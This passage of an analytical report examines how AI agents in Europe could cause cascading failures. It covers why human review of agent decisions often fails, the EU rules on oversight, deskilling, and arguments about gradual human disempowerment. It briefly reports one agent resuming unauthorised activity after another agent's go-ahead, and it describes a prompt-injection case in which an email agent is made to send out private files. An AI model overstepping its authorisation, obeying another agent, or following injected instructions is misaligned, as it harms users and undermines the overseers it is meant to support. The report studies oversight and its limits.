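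Speed raises *R* because it leaves less time for such a check. The town has some chance to correct the record first if the housing association collects income figures once a month, but almost none if the association's agent collects them every minute. Tight coupling, when one system acts on another's output with no delay, reserve or check between them, has a similar effect. A lack of substitutes also raises *R*, because a hospital with only one blood supplier must cancel operations when that supplier's system fails.

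The formula assumes that *R* stays constant throughout the cascade, but people often lower *R* by responding once they notice a problem. They can also raise it, for example by withdrawing money from a bank after hearing that its systems have failed. The formula shows why a modest safeguard can matter so much, but it does not give the value of *R* for any real service.

Cascades between AI agents have already occurred in testing. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent resumed unauthorised activity after another posted a go-ahead. There is less evidence from everyday use, partly because incident rules are not well suited to events involving several systems.

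### Cascades in financial markets

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that had already fallen more than 4% dropped another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. This "flash crash" long predates generative AI, but it shows how programs can produce a result their owners did not want.

According to the US regulators' report, an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

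The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in these futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Such a pause, known as a circuit breaker, lowers *R* by giving people and programs time to respond before the next round of sales. But the pause covered only the futures market, and many shares continued to trade at absurd prices for several minutes, some for as little as a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

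Investigators still disagree about how much the fund's order contributed. Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, later pleaded guilty in the United States to manipulating the same market, including on the day of the crash. Misuse may therefore have been part of the cause. But the reactions of other firms' programs, which Sarao did not write, turned falling prices into a crash.

In Europe, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, examined whether AI could cause similar trouble. They wrote the report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. They rank speed fifth in importance among the features of AI that could increase risk. The four ranked higher are the difficulty of monitoring AI, dependence on a few providers, the use of similar models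 and excessive trust, and a faster circuit breaker would do little about most of them.

The report calls for measures including stronger circuit breakers and changes to the capital and cash that banks must hold. These proposals are based on how AI could affect finance. The report does not claim that generative AI has already caused a financial crisis, and it says authorities need to know more about how widely financial firms use it.

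The European Central Bank warned in its *Financial Stability Review* of May 2024 that reliance on a few AI suppliers could lead firms to behave alike. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and so amplify a shock. A 2024 survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of responding firms used AI, but that only 2% of their uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey does not cover agents that firms have adopted since.

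European markets already have safeguards against fast cascades. EU rules require trading venues to be able to halt trading after a sharp price movement, and firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The UK has similar rules. EU financial firms must also keep backups and plan how to leave a supplier of critical IT services, which in principle addresses the lack of substitutes.

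In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it but let the rest through to a trading algorithm, which followed the order and sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled it. Share prices in several countries fell briefly.

Circuit breakers also work only where a price can trigger them. If several banks' AI agents read the same news about a region and stop lending there, no exchange halts trading, and local firms may run out of money over several weeks. This cascade is hypothetical, but none of the trading safeguards would stop it.

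### Cascades in electricity supply

Electricity grids can fail faster than people can respond. On 28 April 2025, a blackout hit almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Investigators found that grid voltage had risen too high and that power plants had disconnected to protect their equipment. Some of these plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. Some may have disconnected earlier than they should have, but much of the equipment worked as designed.

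To stop some cascades, grids automatically cut off some customers when demand exceeds supply. This defence activated that day but could not prevent the collapse. Engineers had designed it mainly for power shortages, and cutting demand can raise voltage. A safeguard against one kind of cascade may therefore fail to stop another, or even make it worse.

Backup systems limited the harm. Hospitals switched to generators, and power from France and Morocco helped the operators restart the grid. They had restored almost all of it by the next morning. But mobile networks and card payments failed in many places, partly because their backup batteries ran out.

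Cecchetti and colleagues raise the possibility that a failure in an AI system controlling an energy grid could spread to payments and trading and cause a financial crisis. The blackout showed that a power failure can disrupt payments, but investigators did not attribute it to AI and it did not cause a financial crisis, so those parts of the scenario remain conjecture.

Agents in people's homes could cause a smaller problem without any of them making a mistake. Suppose 100,000 households have agents that charge their electric cars as cheaply as possible, and a lower tariff starts at midnight. Each agent saves its household money by starting to charge then. If each charger draws 7 kilowatts, demand jumps at once by 700 megawatts, about the output of a large power-station unit.

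Great Britain requires new home electric car chargers to wait for a random period, normally up to ten minutes, before they respond to a change such as a new tariff, so that they do not all start together. The owner can override the delay, and an AI agent with the owner's permissions could do the same to finish charging sooner. If many agents did so, demand would still jump suddenly.

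## Why human review often fails to catch bad decisions

A car charger that waits a few random minutes and an exchange that pauses trading both limit harm even if nobody notices a problem. For decisions about people, organisations more often rely on an employee to catch mistakes. European law also relies on this employee, who often has little chance of stopping a bad decision.

### What a reviewer needs

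A reviewer can stop a bad decision only if she notices that something is wrong, understands the problem, has time to investigate, has the authority to refuse, and can still reverse the effects. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), has a similar list and adds that the reviewer should be free from pressure to agree.

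Wrong decisions are hard to notice because they usually look like right ones. The caseworker who confirms the housing-benefit award sees an income and a benefit that both look ordinary. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when the evidence in front of them gives them reason to doubt it, which researchers call automation bias. Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the rate fell from 80% to 20%.

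A reviewer may also notice a detail without understanding why it matters. The caseworker might see the holiday pay on the payslip but not know that the town exempts it, especially if she has stopped doing these calculations herself. An explanation from the agent may not help, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for a wrong figure as easily as for a right one.

Reviewers can have too little time to catch a bad decision. According to The Parliament Magazine, a self-driving car in the United States alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes, long enough for the operator's attention to lapse. Office work is slower, but a caseworker who must confirm 200 awards in an eight-hour day still has less than two and a half minutes for each.

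A reviewer can have formal authority to override an AI agent but find that authority hard to use in practice. If a caseworker must write a justification whenever she overrides the agent but not when she agrees with it, agreeing is easier. If her manager counts completed cases, each override also makes her look slow.

Finally, a reviewer may act too late. Even one who meets every other condition for effective review cannot take back a letter already sent to a violent partner's home.

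Human review fails if any of these five conditions fails. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 33% of cases (0.8⁵). Perfecting one condition, for instance by training staff until they always understood the problem, would raise that to only about 41%.

### Invented sources and a football match that never happened

Two European cases show how false AI output can get past several people who could have checked it. Officials wrote and approved the documents in both cases, so no AI system made either decision.

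In March 2025, journalists found that a report by the municipality of Tromsø, in northern Norway, cited research that did not exist. The report supported a proposal to close schools and kindergartens. The journalists could trace only seven of its 18 listed sources. One of the others was a book attributed to a real education professor who had not written it. The municipality admitted that staff had used AI, apologised and halted the process.

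Anyone who had searched for the professor's book would have found the problem within minutes. But a familiar name and a plausible title give a reader little reason to search, and each official may assume that whoever wrote the report had read its sources. The error was found before the council closed any schools because the report was public and people affected by it had a reason to read it closely, whereas a benefit decision about one family rarely gets such scrutiny.

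In England, West Midlands Police supplied intelligence about supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv before its match against Aston Villa in November 2025. Birmingham's safety advisory group, which includes the council and the emergency services, decided that the visiting supporters should not attend. The intelligence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that had never taken place. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI and blamed a web search for the mistake. In January 2026 he corrected this and disclosed that the false match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He retired the same month.

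The invented match was one of several inaccuracies. The police inspectorate also found that the force had looked for evidence to support the ban it preferred, so the ban might have gone ahead without Copilot's error. People check a claim less carefully when it supports a conclusion they already want. The chief constable's first account shows how hard it can be to find the source of an error afterwards, since readers can't tell from a false sentence in a finished document which software produced it.

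### What review can catch in a day

Suppose an organisation's AI agents make 10,000 decisions a day and 100 of them (1%) are wrong. If staff check a random 500 (5%), they see five of the errors on average. If they catch 60% of those, they stop three, and the other 97 take effect.

Checking every decision takes a lot of staff time. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 decisions a day would take about 83 hours to review, more than ten people could do in an eight-hour day without breaks. If 100 of those decisions were wrong and the reviewers caught 60% of them, 40 would get through each day.

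| What staff check | Decisions checked | Errors among them | Errors stopped | Hours at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 5% | 500 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 100 | 60 | 83 |
| The riskiest 5%, if it contains 40% of the errors | 500 | 40 | 24 | 4 |

The last row shows how much depends on which decisions people check. If errors cluster in recognisable cases, such as payslips with unusual amounts, reviewers who check those cases can stop eight times as many errors in the same four hours. The organisation could also give each of those 500 decisions ten minutes, which would take 83 hours. But targeting checks this way works only for kinds of error that somebody has thought to look for.

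Staff who review a random sample stop few errors, but they can estimate how common errors are. If a provider's update doubled the error rate, they would catch about six errors a day instead of about three, and the increase should be clear within two weeks. They would need to allow for the errors they miss, since catching three in 500 suggests an error rate of 0.6% when the true rate is 1%.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly question 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, they raise 198 false alarms alongside the 60 real errors they catch, so more than three-quarters of their objections are mistaken. A manager who sees this may press them to object less. And a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time, which makes it hard to stay alert.

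### How often people approve what an agent does

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before it ran most commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. If only one in a hundred was dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Researchers can find out what reviewers miss only if they know which commands were dangerous.

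Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. If the reviewers of 10,000 decisions a day caught errors at the 13.6% rate, they would spend 83 hours to stop about 14 of the 100 errors instead of 60.

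An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The human testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so a person reviewing whatever the software let through would have added very little in this test.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with that automated check, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk. They might have been more careful at work, although they knew they were being evaluated. An automated reviewer may share the agent's blind spots if the two run on similar models, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

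Real users found ways to avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped them, and almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved certain commands in advance. Anthropic calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An organisation that adds approval requests to make an agent safer may therefore scrutinise each one less.

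The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some surely just wanted something different, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans they caught, but it does show that they were reading the plans. People can compare a plan with what they asked for before the agent has done anything, whereas a single command deep in a task may mean little to them.

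### Biased advice to professionals in Italy and Germany

The radiologists and the software testers accepted too much, but an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a different problem. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminated.

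They first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide, in a game, how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train prediction models, which were simpler than generative AI. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third chose without AI, a third with advice from the fair version and a third with advice from the generic one. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen had done well.

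Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in a conference abstract that participants choosing between two applicants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Choosing at random would have matched the advice half the time, so the researchers describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI's recommendations, whether they had the biased or the unbiased version.

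Even this weak influence changed whom participants chose. Those without AI favoured women, those with the fair version favoured neither sex, and those with the generic version favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. Participants' own preferences mattered as much with AI as without it, and the fair version did not reduce bias by nationality.

These reviewers were clearly warned and completely free to refuse, yet they gave biased advice as much weight as fair advice. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them asked for better guidance on when to override an AI system and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well. They also put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. The experiment involved only a few euros and applicants who were strangers, so the results may not carry over to a real bank. However, a real bank is also unlikely to warn its reviewers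 that its software discriminates.

The radiologists trusted the machine too much, and the recruiters too little. In both experiments, people's trust did not depend enough on how reliable the advice was.

### What EU law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including those that assess claims for public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot signs of malfunction, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

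The two articles cover most of what a reviewer needs, but they don't set a minimum time per decision or the share of errors she must catch. A town could train its caseworkers, give them a button to reject awards and still expect them to confirm 200 a day. Standards, regulators and courts will determine whether that counts as effective oversight. For some biometric identification systems, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

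Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

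A decision can count as "solely" automated under the GDPR even if an employee approves it. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must actually consider the relevant data. A housing-benefit award that a caseworker confirms in two seconds may therefore still be a solely automated decision.

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, both companies could avoid the rules on automated decisions, because the bank could say that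 a person had decided and SCHUFA could deny making any decision.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that supplies a town with eligibility scores which caseworkers nearly always follow. But the Court did not say how often users must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Staff who accept 97% of recommendations are much closer to the SCHUFA case than the participants in the Joint Research Centre's study, who followed 55%. Even a 97% rate does not prove that staff draw strongly on the recommendations, since they might have examined every case and agreed.

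The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of changes to its digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025, has not changed Article 22 so far. The part that became law in July 2026 amended the AI Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems. A separate part would reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. That part apparently had not become law by autumn 2026, so the existing text and the SCHUFA ruling still apply.

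The UK has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant automated decisions if people can get information about them, contest them and obtain human intervention. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. It defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so British organisations also have to show what their reviewers contribute.

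### Approvals, permissions and the "rule of 2"

If people cannot pay attention to everything, an organisation can require their approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. AEPD's examples are permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. If 100 of the 10,000 daily decisions are of this kind, one person can spend almost five minutes on each. Nannini and colleagues argue that checking such actions afterwards is inadequate when the remaining risk is unacceptable, and that software should stop the agent until someone confirms. Meanwhile, parts of the task that don't depend on the answer can continue.

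Permissions do not rely on anyone's attention. An agent that summarises emails needs to read them, so its deployer can give it a connection that has no function for sending or deleting. Nannini and colleagues contrast this with an instruction such as "do not delete files", which they do not regard as a security control because the model may not follow it. But permissions cannot prevent errors in work the agent has to do. The housing-benefit agent must be able to calculate income, so no sensible limit on its permissions would stop it from wrongly counting holiday pay.

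The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) also recommends a "rule of 2" as a starting point, which developers adapted for agents from browser security. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing input from sources the organisation does not control, accessing sensitive information, and acting automatically. AEPD gives the example of an email agent that reads messages from anyone, can search private files and sends replies by itself. A stranger could write a message that makes it send those files out.

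The housing-benefit agent breaks this rule because it reads documents that applicants upload, queries the population register and orders payments. The town could fix this by requiring a caseworker to approve the agent's letters and payments. It could instead cut off the agent's access to personal data, but then the agent could hardly process a claim. So in practice, following the rule often means relying on a human reviewer, despite her limitations. The rule also guards mainly against manipulation, so an agent could comply fully and still underpay the woman with the holiday pay. AEPD calls the rule a minimum focused on cybersecurity and lists the accuracy and completeness of input data as a separate concern.

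The authority suggests that two people check each decision that has a large effect on people's rights. If each independently catches 60% of errors, together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 40% for one person. The gain shrinks if the second person sees the same misleading screen, or checks less carefully because they know a colleague has already approved the case.

### Approval rules for shopping agents

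The European Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would let consumers decide how much to review when software can conclude contracts on their behalf. The first time a consumer uses such an agent, she would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none, and she could change her mind at any time. She could set criteria for which contracts need confirmation, such as a maximum price or a time limit, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026).

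Whatever she chose, if the agent's provider were paid for proposing a contract, or had another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation every time. The Irish law firm William Fry points out in *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) that an agent funded by subscriptions could then buy freely, while one funded by commissions would have to keep asking. A shop's own assistant might never be able to buy from the shop's catalogue without asking.

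A price limit is likely to protect people better than asking them to confirm everything, because it works even when they have stopped reading the requests. The conflict rule requires a request for confirmation where a consumer most needs one, with an explanation of why she should be suspicious. But if most free AI agents are funded by commissions, she may see so many of these requests that she approves them as readily as Claude Code's users approved commands.

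Under the proposal, national law would determine who pays when an agent misreads an instruction, and the rules for agents do not cover financial services. The proposal now goes to the European Parliament and the Council, which may change it. It would apply 12 months after entering into force. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether it would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

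### Where review works

The best European evidence for well-designed review comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. The AI group required 44% fewer readings and had about the same rate of false alarms.

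This software is not generative AI, and radiologists have years of training in the judgement they are reviewing. Wrong suggestions may still have misled some of them, as they misled the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. The trial measured how well radiologists and software performed together, which can improve even if radiologists sometimes follow bad advice. Its results support using the software to direct radiologists' limited attention to the cases most likely to need it.

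A single attentive person can also stop an agent. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a software maintainer refused the malicious code. The maintainer could read the code, had the final say, and made the decision before it became part of the project.

An organisation can test whether its own reviewers do as well by occasionally giving them cases it knows are wrong, as Anthropic did. Airports test their security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. These tests give reviewers regular practice and show them at once what they missed, which the professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed said they lacked.

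The housing-benefit office could combine several of these measures. Its software could send a case to a caseworker whenever one payslip is more than 10% higher than the others, and hold the award until she decides. It could show her the original payslip beside the town's list of exempt payments, so she would see €450 marked as holiday pay next to a rule that exempts it. This check would miss an exempt payment that arrived in equal amounts every month, so caseworkers would still need to recalculate a random sample of cases from the original documents.

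## How reliance on AI decisions can do harm slowly

Caseworkers can recalculate the housing-benefit agent's awards only as long as they know how. If the agent does that work for years, experienced staff get out of practice and new staff may never learn. Checking individual awards would not reveal this loss of skill, because every award could still be correct.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the decline of a skill through long disuse. Delegating a task to AI may be reasonable, and even efficient, each time, but doing so repeatedly erodes the skill.

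### How a town comes to depend on its agent

Suppose a town's 14 caseworkers handle 10,000 housing-benefit claims a year, at about two hours each. An AI agent takes over the simple claims in the first year and most of the others by the third. The caseworkers now see only unusual cases, so they rarely work through an ordinary claim from start to finish.

Over five years, ten of them retire or change jobs, and the town does not replace them because the agent does their work. The town also cancels its training course and stops updating the manual. Cuts like these can begin before an agent is good enough to justify them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect AI to take over a task, employers have less reason to train staff for it and workers have less reason to learn it.

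By this time the agent has written most of the files it consults. Suppose that last year it wrongly counted a woman's holiday pay as income and recorded €1,550 a month. This year she correctly reports €1,400, which looks like an unexplained drop, so the agent asks her for proof. The same errors distort the town's tests when it compares a new version's decisions with past awards. If holiday pay was wrongly counted in 80 of 1,000 past awards, a version that follows the town's regulations matches only 920, while one that repeats the mistake matches all 1,000, so the town keeps the error if it picks the version with more matches.

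In the sixth year, an auditor discovers the holiday-pay mistake. In the first year, the town could have switched the agent off within a week, because all 14 caseworkers still worked there. Now only four remain, and they can handle fewer than 3,000 claims a year. More than 7,000 would go unprocessed in the year it might take to recruit and train ten more caseworkers. Keeping the agent may now be the sensible choice, even though the council would never have bought it with that fault. The supplier can also raise its price, since it knows the town cannot easily leave.

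The council never voted to depend on the agent. It only approved, each year, a budget that left the empty posts unfilled.

This town is hypothetical. Evidence from real workplaces mostly concerns the loss of skill, and the most discussed study comes from Poland.

### Polish endoscopists after the arrival of AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the live video. This software recognises images and is not generative AI. Doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it, so Budzyń and colleagues (2025) could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

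The comparison covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced endoscopists. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted examinations (226 of 795) before the software arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the fall reflects lost skill, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one of every 17 patients examined.

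However, the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something other than the software may have changed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites published criticisms that the patients differed in ways that affect detection and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

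A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less well-validated measure than adenoma detection.

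| | Poland, 19 experienced | Norway, 6 experienced | Norway, 7 less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | – | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after its introduction (Poland) or removal (Norway) | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group's results differed significantly from where they had started. But the trial could have missed a modest loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall to roughly 23%, and some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase.

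Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the second period, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Even a temporary loss would be a problem for a benefits office whose AI agent suddenly fails, because its staff would have to take over before they had regained their skill.

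In both countries, doctors still carried out every examination themselves. A caseworker whose agent settles whole claims gets far less practice, so she could lose more skill. She can, however, look up a regulation she has forgotten, which a doctor can't do with a growth he missed.

### Learning with generative AI

Most experiments with generative AI test whether people learn a new skill rather than whether they lose one they already have. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, in which unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4 raised practice grades by 48%. When these students later sat an exam without the tutor, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The review also describes a randomised study of 52 software developers learning a new programming library. Those with AI assistance scored about 50%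 on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without.

The tool's design can make a large difference. A version of the school tutor that guided students through problems largely avoided the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

A more recent randomised experiment found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants investigated a problem with or without an AI assistant, then answered questions about it without help. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than those who had worked alone, and those with less education did slightly better. But the questions came straight after the task and concerned the same problem, so they did not test whether anyone had gained or lost a lasting skill.

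*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a study in which people solved logic puzzles. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Part of this gap may be because weaker solvers asked for help more often. Participants' speed with AI also overstated how well they would do without it, so a manager who sees only assisted results cannot tell what her staff could do alone.

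None of these experiments shows that generative AI causes lasting skill loss, and none took place in a public agency. They give more reason to worry about the town's new recruits than about its veterans. A decline among veterans is also easier to detect, because the town can compare their results with those from before they used the agent. A recruit who has always worked with the agent has no such results, and may seem competent until somebody asks her to calculate an award by hand.

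### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They start from the claim that economies and states serve people fairly well at present because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people. A government needs workers who pay taxes, soldiers who fight and officials who carry out its decisions, so it has had reason to provide schools and extend political rights even when its leaders cared little for the public.

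If AI does most of the work that citizens do now, governments need their citizens less. A government funded by taxes on AI profits loses less revenue when its citizens are poorly educated or unhappy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. A government can also use AI to enforce a rule that human officials might have resisted. A caseworker who considers a rule cruel can object, delay or resign, while an AI agent may apply it to 10,000 people overnight.

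People's deliberate control also weakens. Strikes achieve little if an employer can replace the strikers with software. Elections change less if politicians rely on AI to advise them on legislation, draft it and implement it.

Competition makes it hard to limit reliance on AI, because firms and countries that keep people in charge may fall behind those that do not. Losses of human influence in one area also spread to others. For example, companies that grow rich through automation can lobby for rules that allow more of it. Eventually people may be unable to influence what happens to them or, in the extreme case, to secure food and land. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and each one does exactly what its user asked.

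The first part of this argument rests on history, and the rest is a forecast. The comparison with oil states supports it only partly, because Norway has great oil wealth and remains a stable democracy. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state depends less on its citizens' taxes. The forecast also assumes that AI will outperform people at almost all work. Earlier machines took over narrower tasks, and people moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may be able to do the new tasks too.

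### Sudden and accumulated catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and typically happens because an AI system far more intelligent than people pursues a goal that conflicts with their survival. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until an event that a healthier society could have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

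Her illustration is set in 2040, when fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, attackers use networks of household devices against power grids, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated many jobs. Several of these harms involve deliberate misuse, so the scenario covers more than unintended consequences. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. In a cascade of failures, each disruption would slightly increase how many further failures a single failure causes, until a shock that would once have died out keeps spreading.

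Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a visible collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe one that needs no trigger and could unfold in a growing economy with low crime and efficient public services. Because a government that watched only for outages and crises would miss it, they suggest measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make.

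### Whether voters, courts and competitors would correct course

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. They depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight back, and the course of events could branch or reverse. He does not expect this to be peaceful, and the greatest disruption might come from conflict over what people expect AI to do, before it has done it.

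People can resist these harms through existing institutions. Voters can remove a council whose AI agent underpays people, and courts can overturn its decisions. A company that has kept its skilled staff can win customers when its rivals' systems fail.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such checks would be enough. Influence between institutions can also work against the public, as when the tobacco industry used its wealth to shape policy and opinion. A remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI profits and supports people who have lost their jobs, those people stop depending on employers and depend more on a state that needs them less. A country that acts alone to limit AI may fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

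Much of this disagreement is about whether people will notice problems in time and still be able to correct them easily. A newly elected council could order the town's agent switched off, but it would still have only four caseworkers. A court can help only if an applicant suspects that her award is wrong. Competition does not help her, because she cannot apply to another town. These limits make lasting dependence plausible for a single agency. They are much weaker evidence that humanity would permanently lose control, which would require correction to fail in almost every country and institution.

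### What EU rules can miss

Authorities applying EU law may also be slow to act against this kind of harm. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), a report from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that EU rules on AI, online platforms and product safety focus on technical faults, illegal content and harm to identifiable individuals. Cumulative harm may involve none of these. Millions of lawful recommendations on a shopping site can change what a population buys or believes if they push in the same direction, even though no single one hurts anybody.

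Market surveillance authorities check products and other regulators supervise online services, but no single authority is responsible for the combined effect on society. Although the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks, according to Kommerskollegium it sets no enforceable threshold at which a gradual, lawful erosion of people's judgement or of democracy would trigger action.

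The Swedish report mainly concerns influence on consumers and users, and it acknowledges that researchers still debate the size of some of these effects. It applies to public agencies only by analogy, but the gap there is similar. An inspector could find that the town's agent makes few errors, that applicants can appeal and that a caseworker oversees it, even though the last person able to train a new caseworker retires that year.

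Kommerskollegium also warns that the EU could come to depend on foreign AI as it does on foreign semiconductors, consuming a lot, controlling little and negotiating from a weak position. It wants EU policymakers to recognise collective harm as a distinct risk, but it proposes no new legislation. It insists that authorities be able to measure the effects of any new rule.

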